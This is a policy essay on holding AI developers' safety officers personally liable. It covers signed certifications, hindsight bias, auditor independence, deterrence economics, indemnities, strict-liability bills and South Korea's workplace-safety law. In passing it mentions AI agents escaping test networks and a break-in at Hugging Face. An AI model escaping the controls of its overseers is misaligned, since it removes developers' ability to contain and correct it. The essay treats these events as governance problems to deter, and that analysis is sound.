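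An executive who never checked her company's controls might plead that she didn't know they were weak. But if she signed a certificate saying she had evaluated them, she can be held liable for that false statement. In 2014 the SEC brought such a case against Marc Sherman, chief executive of a small computer company called QSGI, accusing him of falsely stating that he had taken part in evaluating the company's controls.

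Cases that rest mainly on a certificate are unusual. The SEC tends to add a false certification charge to a broader accounting case, and prosecutors have seldom used section 906. The best-known prosecutions followed a fraud at HealthSouth, a chain of hospitals. Weston Smith, a former finance chief, pleaded guilty in 2003 to charges that included false certification. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive, said that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him on every count in 2005. When the law punishes only people who knew a certificate was false, prosecutors must still prove that the person who signed it knew.

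California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar requirement. Legislators had removed the threat of perjury, but the final text still required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a yearly statement of compliance and describe how they had verified compliance. That description was arguably the most useful part, because an investigator could have checked it against the company's calendars and logs. SB 53 requires no such signed statement, and it also omits SB 1047's yearly outside audits, as the law firm ZwillGen notes.

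A certificate for AI would work best if it were limited to facts that the signer can find out. "I read the results of these six evaluations on these dates" is true or false, whereas "The model is acceptably safe" is an opinion, which a prosecutor could prove false only by showing that the signer did not believe it. An executive who has to sign a certificate also tends to ask her subordinates to sign their own first. She may then pass on their assurances without asking what they were based on, as Carlos Abarca of TSB did with a supplier's assurance.

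### The drawbridge experiment

Even with complete records, a judge has to decide whether the officer's choice was reasonable, and often already knows what happened next. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes two errors this knowledge causes. Hindsight bias makes a bad outcome seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless.

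Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured the effect with 76 students at Stanford University. Each student listened to a recording of about 30 minutes, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city employed an operator to raise the bridge in the shipping season and had to decide whether to keep one there in winter as well. If ice or debris got stuck under the lowered bridge, the river could flood. A winter operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do about $1 million of damage. Under Learned Hand's formula the operator was therefore worth hiring if

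*P* > 100,000 / 1,000,000 = 10 per cent

where *P* is the chance of a preventable flood in any year.

Each student heard one of three versions, chosen at random. In the foresight version, a planning committee was deciding whether to hire the operator. In the hindsight version, the city had decided not to, a loose barge and ice had blocked the river in the first winter, and a flooded bakery was suing. The same actors gave nearly the same evidence in both. A weather expert, for example, testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. The third version repeated the hindsight trial, but the judge also warned the students about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently.

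| Version | Students | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 25 | 6 (24%) |
| Hindsight | 26 | 15 (57.7%) |
| Hindsight with a warning | 25 | 14 (56%) |

Across the two trial groups, 56.9 per cent of students held the city liable for a choice that 76 per cent of the foresight group had made themselves. The trial groups also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood than the foresight group did. The warning made no significant difference. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that this was because, unlike people in experiments where such methods had worked, the students did not have to write down alternative outcomes.

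The study found a gap of 33 percentage points, but its groups were small, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere between about 11 and 54. The participants were students who decided alone, and the trial versions left out the usual instruction that the bakery had to prove its case. A trial also encourages people to assign blame, unlike a planning meeting, so the format may explain some of the gap. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that this would make no difference to a defendant, who faces a trial either way.

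Later experiments, which used different stories and were not exact replications, found similar results. Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi found in 1998 that people who knew about an accident judged it more foreseeable and the defendant more negligent. Strohmaier and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2021 for judgments about company directors, whose role is closer to that of a head of AI safety than a city council's is. Other studies have found that the bias grows with the severity of the harm, so an officer on trial after an AI catastrophe would be most at risk from it.

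A bad outcome can still be fair evidence, as *Hindsight Evidence* discusses. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a test plan carried a 1 per cent or a 20 per cent risk of escape. After an escape, the probability that it was the riskier plan rises to

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95 per cent

So he has good reason to examine the plan more closely, but he has learned much less about whether the officer could have known, when she approved it, which kind of plan it was.

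### Judging a decision before anything has happened

An inspector who examines Tuesday's approval on Thursday, while the test is running normally, is in the same position as the students at the planning meeting, because he knows of no escape that could bias his judgement. If the duty is a list of acts, hindsight has little effect even if the agent escapes on Friday, because whether the password record existed does not depend on anyone's estimate of a probability. Hindsight can more easily distort the assessment of a reasonable-steps duty, because somebody has to judge the risk.

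Early inspection may produce the opposite error. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people judging a risk in advance may underestimate it if it has never materialised, so an inspector might be as complacent as the officer. Inspectors are also likely to visit companies that have just been in the news, which reintroduces some hindsight.

Two legal scholars have proposed splitting a trial so that jurors judge the defendant's care before they learn the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that this is practical, because jurors can guess that a trial follows an accident. A regulator could hide the outcome more easily by giving several safety leads the file as it stood on Tuesday morning, mixed with files from tests that went well, and asking which ones they would have approved. If most would have approved hers, it would be hard to call her careless. Their answers would also add to the scarce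 evidence of what competent peers do. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, but a standard written by three developers could reflect what suits them.

### Assessors, staff and lawyers

Outside assessors could supply evidence that a company would not volunteer. In November 2026 OpenAI brought in staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them access similar to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee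 OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards for such assessments exist yet.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. These terms are better than silence, and the need for confirmation guards against gossip. But if an engineer told Apollo that the head of safety knew about the open server, her employer would have a say in whether anyone outside heard about it. An authority that could summon witnesses would not need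 the company's permission.

Who pays an auditor also affects what the auditor finds. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists reported in 2013 that these auditors had recorded 7 per cent of plants as exceeding the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. The FRONTIER Act would let each developer choose its own verification organisation, which is closer to the old system in Gujarat.

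Staff can explain things that documents leave out, such as whether anyone expected an approval meeting to end in a refusal. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and argued publicly that the industry's problem is its culture more than any specific rule. A person in his position could be a valuable witness, but an investigator would have to ask him about specific dates and documents, because even well-informed criticism of a culture doesn't prove that a particular colleague skipped a check.

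Legal privilege can make some of the best evidence unavailable. In the United States, a company can usually refuse to hand over what employees tell its lawyers so that it can get legal advice, though the privilege does not cover the underlying facts. A company that has its lawyers run every incident review may therefore be able to withhold the most candid account. Courts sometimes reject such claims. After a hacker stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, a federal court ordered the bank to give a consultant's report on the theft to the people suing it, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons. The privilege also belongs to the company, so an officer may be unable to use a memo that would clear her. A law that requires routine records of each check, kept apart from any legal advice, would help both the officer and the investigator.

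### Paper compliance

People who know their records can be used against them start to write with that in mind. *The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, describes how auditors often examine a company's system for checking its work instead of the work itself. Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. An auditor can then reassure everyone by reporting that every form is complete, though nobody has looked at what the forms describe.

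The sociologist Lauren Edelman found something similar in American employment law. After Congress banned discrimination, employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Some of these worked and others were largely symbolic. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that judges came to accept these structures as evidence of compliance, often without checking whether they worked. Companies thereby helped to define what the law required of them. AI developers could do the same with safety frameworks and safety cases if courts and regulators accept well-organised documentation as proof of care.

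Kierans and colleagues recommend much more documentation, but they recognise that an organisation can comply formally while overlooking uncomfortable knowledge. They cite research that found such "strategic overlooking" in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

An inspector has some ways of telling a real check from a paper one. Real checks find faults. If honest checks of a test network turn up a problem one time in ten, the chance of 50 clean reports in a row is

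0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 per cent

A perfect file would therefore be a reason to investigate but not proof of a breach, since the network may have been unusually well built. He could get stronger evidence by having someone leave a dummy password in the network before a test. If the officer then approves the test, relying on a signed record that the network holds no passwords, the engineer who signed it did not look properly. Whether the officer is also at fault depends on what she had done to make sure the engineer looked properly.

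## What personal sanctions do to behaviour

Inspections do the most good if the risk of getting caught makes officers check their engineers' work. Economists have a fairly clear theory of when a penalty should have that effect, but the evidence from real laws is patchier. Some of it suggests that poorly targeted penalties lead people to keep quiet about problems.

### Paying for the harm or for the omission

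Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compares making people pay for accidents with requiring a minimum level of care. Somebody spends *x* on precautions, and an accident costing *h* happens with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. Society does best when she chooses the *x* that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

Under liability she has a smaller sum to worry about. She cannot pay more than her assets, *y*, and her victims sue only with probability *q*, so she minimises

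*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

In one model of liability and regulation, a person who faces only liability for harm takes too little care whenever the harm could exceed her assets or she might escape a suit. A required minimum level of care avoids both problems because it applies whether or not anyone gets hurt. But the regulator cannot tell who is more dangerous than average, so it has to set one standard for everybody, which is too strict for some people and too lax for others.

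In Shavell's worked example, accidents cost between $10,000 and $100,000. Liability alone works better than the best single standard when people own $80,000 and face a 90 per cent chance of being sued, but the standard works better when they own $60,000 and the chance is 50 per cent. Using both is often best, because liability leads the more dangerous people to take more care than the standard requires. When liability is weak enough, though, adding it to the standard changes nothing, and an officer whose mistake could cost billions is close to that case.

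Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, applies the same reasoning to penalties. Suppose an act is worth 50 to someone and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. Having to pay for any harm deters her only if she owns at least 500. A penalty of 100 imposed whenever she does it, whether or not harm follows, deters her if she owns as little as 50. The difference between these two amounts grows as the harm becomes less likely.

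However, the state has to know which acts are dangerous. Shavell prefers to wait for harm when the state knows much less than the people it regulates, because the harm is evidence of danger. Waiting is also cheaper, since most careless acts never lead to a case. Both points have some force for AI, where regulators know less than developers, but waiting is a poor plan when the harm might be catastrophic.

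### A $60,000 bonus

Suppose an officer can hold up a release until her team finishes a safety test, or let it go ahead. All the numbers here are invented. Skipping the test adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 billion, so the expected harm is

$10 billion / 1,000 = $10 million

She has $20 million, and waiting would cost her a $60,000 bonus. She ought to wait unless the delay would cost other people more than $10 million.

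If the law only makes her pay after a disaster, the most she can lose is everything she owns, and the threat is worth

$20 million / 1,000 = $20,000

That is a third of the bonus, so she skips the test. Now suppose a regulator can fine her $500,000 for skipping it and discovers one such omission in five:

$500,000 / 5 = $100,000

The fine outweighs the bonus, and she waits. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

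| Change to the example | Threat from liability after harm | Threat from a fine for the omission | Does she wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $100,000 | Only if she faces the fine |
| The regulator discovers one omission in 20 | $20,000 | $25,000 | No |
| She owns $80 million | $80,000 | $100,000 | Yes, under either |
| She puts the added risk at 1 in 100,000 | $200 | $100,000 | Only if she faces the fine |
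| Her employer repays 90 per cent of whatever she pays | $2,000 | $10,000 | No |

A $500,000 fine deters omissions only if the regulator discovers more than 12 per cent of them. If it discovers one in five, the fine has to exceed $300,000. Actual fines have been much smaller. Carlos Abarca of TSB paid £81,620, which is an expected fine of about £16,000 if the chance of discovery is one in five.

Liability deters an officer much less if they think harm is unlikely, whereas a fine for failing to act deters them equally whatever they think the risk is. This seems to me the best argument for penalising the omission in AI, where competent people disagree widely about the chance of a disaster and the person who wants to launch has a strong incentive to believe it is low.

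The example also assumes that she decides by average outcomes. A person who dreads losing her house will give the $20 million more weight than the calculation does, so liability will deter her more. Others ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance. Criminologists such as Daniel Nagin have found that the likelihood of punishment generally deters people more than its severity, which favours a moderate fine that inspectors often impose over a ruinous one they rarely impose.

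The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the test reduces the danger. If the regulator has required the wrong test, the fine will be just as effective at getting the officer to run it, but nobody will be safer.

A cheaper remedy is to stop paying her for launching. British rules already require banks to pay their risk and compliance staff independently of the business those staff oversee. If her $60,000 did not depend on the release date, a small fine would be enough.

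### When the company's own liability is not enough

A company that had to pay the whole $10 billion would want her to wait, because skipping the test raises its expected bill by $10 million. It would be willing to pay her the $60,000 if it knew what she was deciding. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) examines what punishing employees can add when the company already pays for all the harm it causes.

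One argument for personal sanctions is that a company often cannot threaten its staff with a large enough penalty to change their behaviour. It can dismiss an employee, but she may soon find another job. It can sue her, but it can collect only the money it can find. The state can fine her and jail her if she doesn't pay.

They illustrate this with an accident costing $500,000, which has a 4 per cent chance of happening if an employee is careless and a 1 per cent chance if she takes care. Care costs her $2,000 in effort, and she needs to clear $30,000 a year to take the job. The company's harshest penalty is to withhold her whole wage after an accident. It offers $32,323, which leaves her with an expected $30,000 if she is careful. If she is careless she can expect

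0.96 × $32,323 ≈ $31,030

so she is careless. If the state adds a $100,000 fine after an accident, the company has to raise the wage to $33,333 to cover the risk, and carelessness now leaves her with

0.96 × $33,333 − 0.04 × $100,000 ≈ $28,000

She takes care, and the company's cost per employee, including its liability, falls from $50,000 to $38,000. On these numbers, the company would be better off under a law that fines its own staff.

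Polinsky and Shavell would make the company pay whether or not it was at fault, but punish employees only for negligence. An employee can then avoid the penalty by meeting the standard of care, which gives her a strong reason to meet it.

These analyses assume that fines come after an accident and that the company can always pay. Neither assumption holds for the worst AI risks. A developer that could cause a trillion-dollar disaster has too little to lose, as does its safety officer, so it may not mind if she skips a safety test. Sanctions on individuals therefore add most when the company cannot pay for the harm or cannot see what its staff are doing. They add little when the company can pay and can see what its staff are doing, because it will then supervise the officer more closely than any inspector would.

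### Who really pays the fine

A company can cancel the effect of a personal fine on an officer by promising to pay it back (an indemnity) or by buying insurance for its officers. In the example, the bonus is worth more to the officer unless she bears at least 60 per cent of the fine herself. Delaware law lets companies indemnify officers who acted in good faith, which would cover many careless omissions.

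Polinsky and Shavell have no objection to indemnities or insurance as long as the employee's liability and the company's add up to the harm. The company or its insurer then loses money when the employee is careless, so it will try to prevent carelessness. That condition fails for a disaster nobody can pay for, and for a breach that did no harm, where the purpose of the fine is to make the employee herself bear the loss.

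Some legislators and regulators have therefore banned these arrangements. The FCA forbids firms from paying fines it imposes on their employees, and New Zealand prohibits insurance against fines under its workplace safety law. An employer could still raise a fined employee's salary the following year, and a regulator would struggle to prove that the raise was compensation for the fine.

A ban on employers paying an officer's penalty should still let them pay her legal fees. An officer who has to fund her own defence may settle a charge she could have beaten. Tim Brown of SolarWinds was a defendant for two years before the SEC dropped its case, and few people could pay for a defence that long themselves.

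### Making the company pay instead

Several proposals would hold companies liable rather than individuals. Gabriel Weil defends strict liability by comparing frontier AI development to keeping wild animals, to which courts already apply it. He has also proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. The developer would then pay for part of the larger risk while it can still afford to, but a jury would have to guess how close the accident came to catastrophe.

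In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states. It would make frontier developers strictly liable once their models caused 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have met any of these thresholds. All the developers that contributed to a model would be liable together.

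The bill's definition of a developer includes any person who controls one through day-to-day authority over the models, but exempts board members who lack that authority. A victim's lawyer might therefore try to sue a chief executive personally, without having to show that he did anything wrong. The bill forbids developers to make their customers indemnify them, but does not stop a developer from indemnifying its own executives.

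The limit in Shavell's model also applies to strict liability. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that strict liability gives a company no financial reason to guard against losses beyond what it could pay, and proposes regulation to fill that gap. Victims may also fail to trace a harm to a particular model, which lowers *q*.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would make the other frontier companies pay any damages that the company at fault can't, in shares that reflect how risky each one is. This would give them a reason to watch one another and share safety tools. But a company may take more risks if its rivals will cover the damage. Friedman's main answer is to make the company at fault exhaust its own money first, though he worries about bankrupting a developer that is close to a safety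 breakthrough. I doubt that rivals would monitor each other well, since they keep their models secret from each other. And if a disaster cost as much as the coronavirus pandemic did in the United States, which Friedman puts at $16 trillion, the whole industry might be unable to pay.

A criminal offence would add public condemnation. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) adapts a British offence under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent such fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company developed and deployed an AI system and that the system caused harm above a set threshold, but not that the system or a manager had a guilty mind. The company would be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. A court could order it to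 build a compliance programme under supervision.

Reversing the burden of proof is fairer here than it would have been for British bankers, because a company keeps records that a former employee no longer has. Slabe also observes that Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI instead of suing, so civil claims cannot be relied on to bring such cases to court. But the offence he proposes requires harm, so a developer that skipped every test would be innocent if no harm followed.

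An opinion piece in Common Dreams wants AI executives to risk prison as well if their companies push ahead with testing without appropriate safeguards.

### Britain's evaluation of its own regime

The Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the Senior Managers Regime in 2020, mainly by surveying and interviewing the people the regime covers. About 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour.

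That is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime. Banks were also under pressure from stricter capital rules and the memory of the 2008 financial crisis. An earlier FCA review found that firms often could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. Managers may well have become more careful about who is in charge of what, as the interviews suggest, but the evidence does not show how many losses the regime prevented.

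### South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act

South Korea has collected far more data on a law that instead punishes people after harm has occurred. The *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2021) targets managers and owners who have caused casualties by violating safety duties. If a worker dies, the responsible manager faces at least a year in prison, a fine, or both. The Act has covered larger workplaces since January 2022 and those with five to 49 workers since January 2024.

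Workplace deaths fell from 644 in 2022 to 598 in 2023 and 589 in 2024, then rose to 605 in 2025, according to Herald Business' *National Assembly Library publishes data report on serious industrial accidents* (2026) and Asia Business Daily's *Last Year, 589 Industrial Accident Deaths... 1.5% Decrease Amid Construction Slump*. In the first nine months of 2026 there were 366 deaths, a fifth fewer than in the same months of 2025.

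The decline is hard to attribute to the Act. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) gives a different series, in which the rate of fatal accidents had already fallen from 15.6 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.3 in 2021, before the Act applied to anyone. 세계일보's *산재 사망 첫 300명대… 강력규제 통했나* reports that the sharp drop in 2026 came during a slump in construction, where the number of insured workers had fallen for 38 months in a row. The labour ministry replies that the number of building sites rose.

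Comparing workplaces of different sizes gives weak evidence that the Act worked. At workplaces that came under the Act in 2024, fatal accidents fell by 7 per cent, from an average of 371 a year in the two years before to 345 in the two years after. At workplaces with fewer than five workers, which are exempt, deaths rose from 88 in 2024 to 116 in 2025. The evidence is weak because the two comparisons cover different years, one counts accidents and the other deaths, and the smallest businesses have the least money for safety with or without a law. Park Kwi-cheon, a law professor quoted in the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Uptick in workplace fatalities wrongfoots Lee's 'war on industrial accidents'* (2025), thinks that strong sanctions reduced deaths at large companies but that penalties alone cannot do the same at small ones.

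The type of accident matters more for AI. Most of the improvement in 2026 came from falls, which are frequent and well understood. Deaths from them dropped from 199 to 124. Deaths in fires and explosions rose from 26 to 38, although there were fewer such accidents (이, 2026, *산재 사망 역대 최저인데…화재·폭발 사망은 46% 늘었다*). At manufacturers with 50 or more workers, which the Act has covered longest, deaths rose from 55 to 72. One factory fire killed 14 people, so a single year is weak evidence, but the Korean figures give no reason to think that the threat of prison prevents rare disasters.

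Prosecutors have also been slow. Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee* reports that 73 per cent of the 1,252 cases surveyed by the National Assembly Research Service were unresolved. Courts acquitted 10.7 per cent of defendants, over three times the usual rate, and suspended 85.7 per cent of sentences. The average fine was 72.8 million won, roughly $50,000. The service found no significant drop in deaths except at workplaces with five to 49 workers. Enforcement has since increased, and courts sentenced 100 people in 2025, up from 28 in 2023.

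The heaviest sentence, 15 years, went to the chief executive of Aricell, a company whose factory fire killed 23 people in 2024. An appeal court cut it to four years in April 2026, according to Kang's *S. Korea* (2026). One reason was that the duty was vague. The safety rules required emergency exits in buildings where people worked with hazardous materials, but did not clearly require them on floors without such work. Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions* treats this as applying the principle of no punishment without law.

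President Lee Jae Myung drew a similar lesson in October 2026, when he said that punishing people for results has little effect and that the state should crack down on missing safety measures before anyone is hurt. He would also rather make the company pay than prosecute its working-level staff. Yet the new company fines his government announced the same day, of up to 5 per cent of operating profit, apply to companies where at least three workers have died within a year.

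### Inspections and prosecutions

Better-designed studies exist for inspections. In 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 workplaces that California's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that it could have inspected but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 per cent more. A later review by Emile Tompa and colleagues found strong evidence that inspections ending in penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties do not.

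Most of those penalties fell on companies, so the studies support checking for breaches before an accident but do not show that the penalty must be personal. There is less research on prosecuting individuals, and it relies largely on interviews.

The most discouraging case is Australian. In 1996 four miners at the Gretley colliery in New South Wales broke through into flooded old workings and drowned. They had relied on government maps that showed the old workings in the wrong place. A court later convicted the mine's operators and some of its managers. Neil Gunningham, a scholar of regulation, interviewed people in the mining industry and concluded in 2007 that such prosecutions could be counterproductive. He found that managers had become defensive, lawyers discouraged frank investigations, and people were wary of taking jobs with legal safety duties.

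Under the state's law at the time, a manager was guilty of his company's offence unless he proved that he had been diligent or had no influence over it. The interviews may therefore be better evidence about an uncertain duty with a reversed burden of proof than about personal liability in general.

### Blame, caution and hiring

Penalties tend to fall on people lower down in an organisation. Before the Korean Act, according to a lawyer quoted by Asia Business Daily, prosecutors punished plant managers while the chief executives who had underfunded the plants went unpunished. The Act was meant to correct that, but in February 2026 a court acquitted the chairman of Sampyo, whose quarry had collapsed two days after the law took effect. The company had a separate chief executive for safety, and prosecutors could not show that the chairman had chosen the dangerous digging method. By contrast,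 Asia Business Daily's *Half of the Convictions Under the Serious Accident Punishment Act* reports that small companies made up more than half of those convicted in the first 31 months.

An AI company could produce the same result by having a junior tester sign every approval, which would make her the liability sink described earlier. Legislators can make this harder by placing the duty on whoever has the power to stop the release.

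Officers may also become too cautious. Polinsky and Shavell warn that when courts make mistakes, employees will do more than the standard requires or give up worthwhile activities, and that people who dislike risk will be the most overcautious. An officer who can be fined for approving a release but never for refusing one can protect herself by refusing. Her employer may reward approval with bonuses and promotions, so a modest fine may only offset that incentive. A large fine for breaching a vague duty could make her too cautious, and she might delay a model that would have helped people or seek too many outside opinions on each decision.

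The effect on hiring depends on how often people are penalised when they have done nothing wrong. If a careful candidate expects a 2 per cent chance each year of wrongly paying $500,000, she needs about $10,000 more in salary to offset the risk, which is a trivial sum for a frontier developer. Disgrace and a ban from the field are harder to price. The people best placed to do the job can also earn as much in research posts without the duty, so a badly drafted law could leave the job to candidates who understand the risk less well.

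### Protecting people who report their own mistakes

Personal sanctions can discourage people from disclosing problems. This side effect should worry AI regulators most, because what an officer can foresee depends on what others have disclosed. Companies have the same incentive to stay silent as their staff. Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties on a whole firm can discourage it from looking for misconduct. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found intrusions it had not noticed. It might have searched less thoroughly if each intrusion had meant an automatic fine for whoever approved the test.

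Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA has run a reporting system for American pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA removes their names before anyone else reads the reports. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the Federal Aviation Administration learns of the violation another way. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the protection does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

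Denmark went further in 2001, when it made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the year after. Most of the increase came from controllers reporting problems they would previously have kept to themselves. Problems can't be fixed if only one controller knows about them, though these figures don't show that accidents fell as a result.

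The whistleblower clauses in AI laws mostly protect an employee from her employer, while the aviation rules protect her from the regulator. If an officer discovers that she approved a test without one of the required records, a similar rule would let her avoid the fine by reporting the mistake within ten days. The officer who skipped a test for her bonus would get no protection, because she did it on purpose. The exclusion of accidents would need careful drafting, because other developers need to hear about events such as an agent escaping without doing damage. A regulator could protect prompt reports of such escapes and still use other evidence to pursue anyone who had ignored a warning.

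### Fines, clawback, bans and prison

Shavell would use fines before prison, because a fine only transfers money, whereas prison requires buildings and guards and deprives society of the prisoner's work. For an omission, a fine set as a percentage of income makes more sense than a fixed sum, because a $50,000 penalty would hurt a junior manager badly but matter very little to someone with $20 million in stock.

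Clawback, which means taking back pay already awarded, can reach those shares. It has to take more than the bonus that tempted her, because a one-in-five chance of losing $60,000 is an expected loss of only $12,000. A company can hold shares back for several years so that the money is there to recover. But it may not want to punish an officer who did what her bosses hoped, so the regulator's finding should trigger the clawback. American rules already require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on wrong accounts, even from executives who did nothing wrong, and forbid the companies from reimbursing them. Taking pay from a blameless person is defensible when the corrected accounts show she never earned it, but it would be much harder to defend for a safety breach.

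A ban from office can be the heaviest financial penalty of all. If an officer earns $1 million a year at a developer and could earn $400,000 elsewhere, a three-year ban costs her

3 × ($1,000,000 − $400,000) = $1.8 million

and even at one chance in five that is a threat of $360,000. A ban also keeps her away from the next company's models, which no fine does. Thomas Haider of MoneyGram accepted one for ignoring repeated warnings about fraud. It would be far too much for a single late record, and enforcing it would require a list of the posts it covers, which AI does not yet have.

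Prison is the one penalty that an employer cannot bear on an employee's behalf. Don Blankenship ran Massey Energy, whose Upper Big Branch mine exploded in 2010, killing 29 people. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to break mine safety rules, an offence that did not require proof that he had caused the explosion. The judge fined him $250,000, a small sum for a man who had earned millions a year, and sent him to prison for a year. But judges are reluctant to jail people who were merely careless, as the suspended sentences in Korea suggest, and the threat of prison deters much less when courts rarely carry it out. The threat is more credible against an officer who forges a test record or knowingly defies an order to stop, because few judges would hesitate to jail someone for that.
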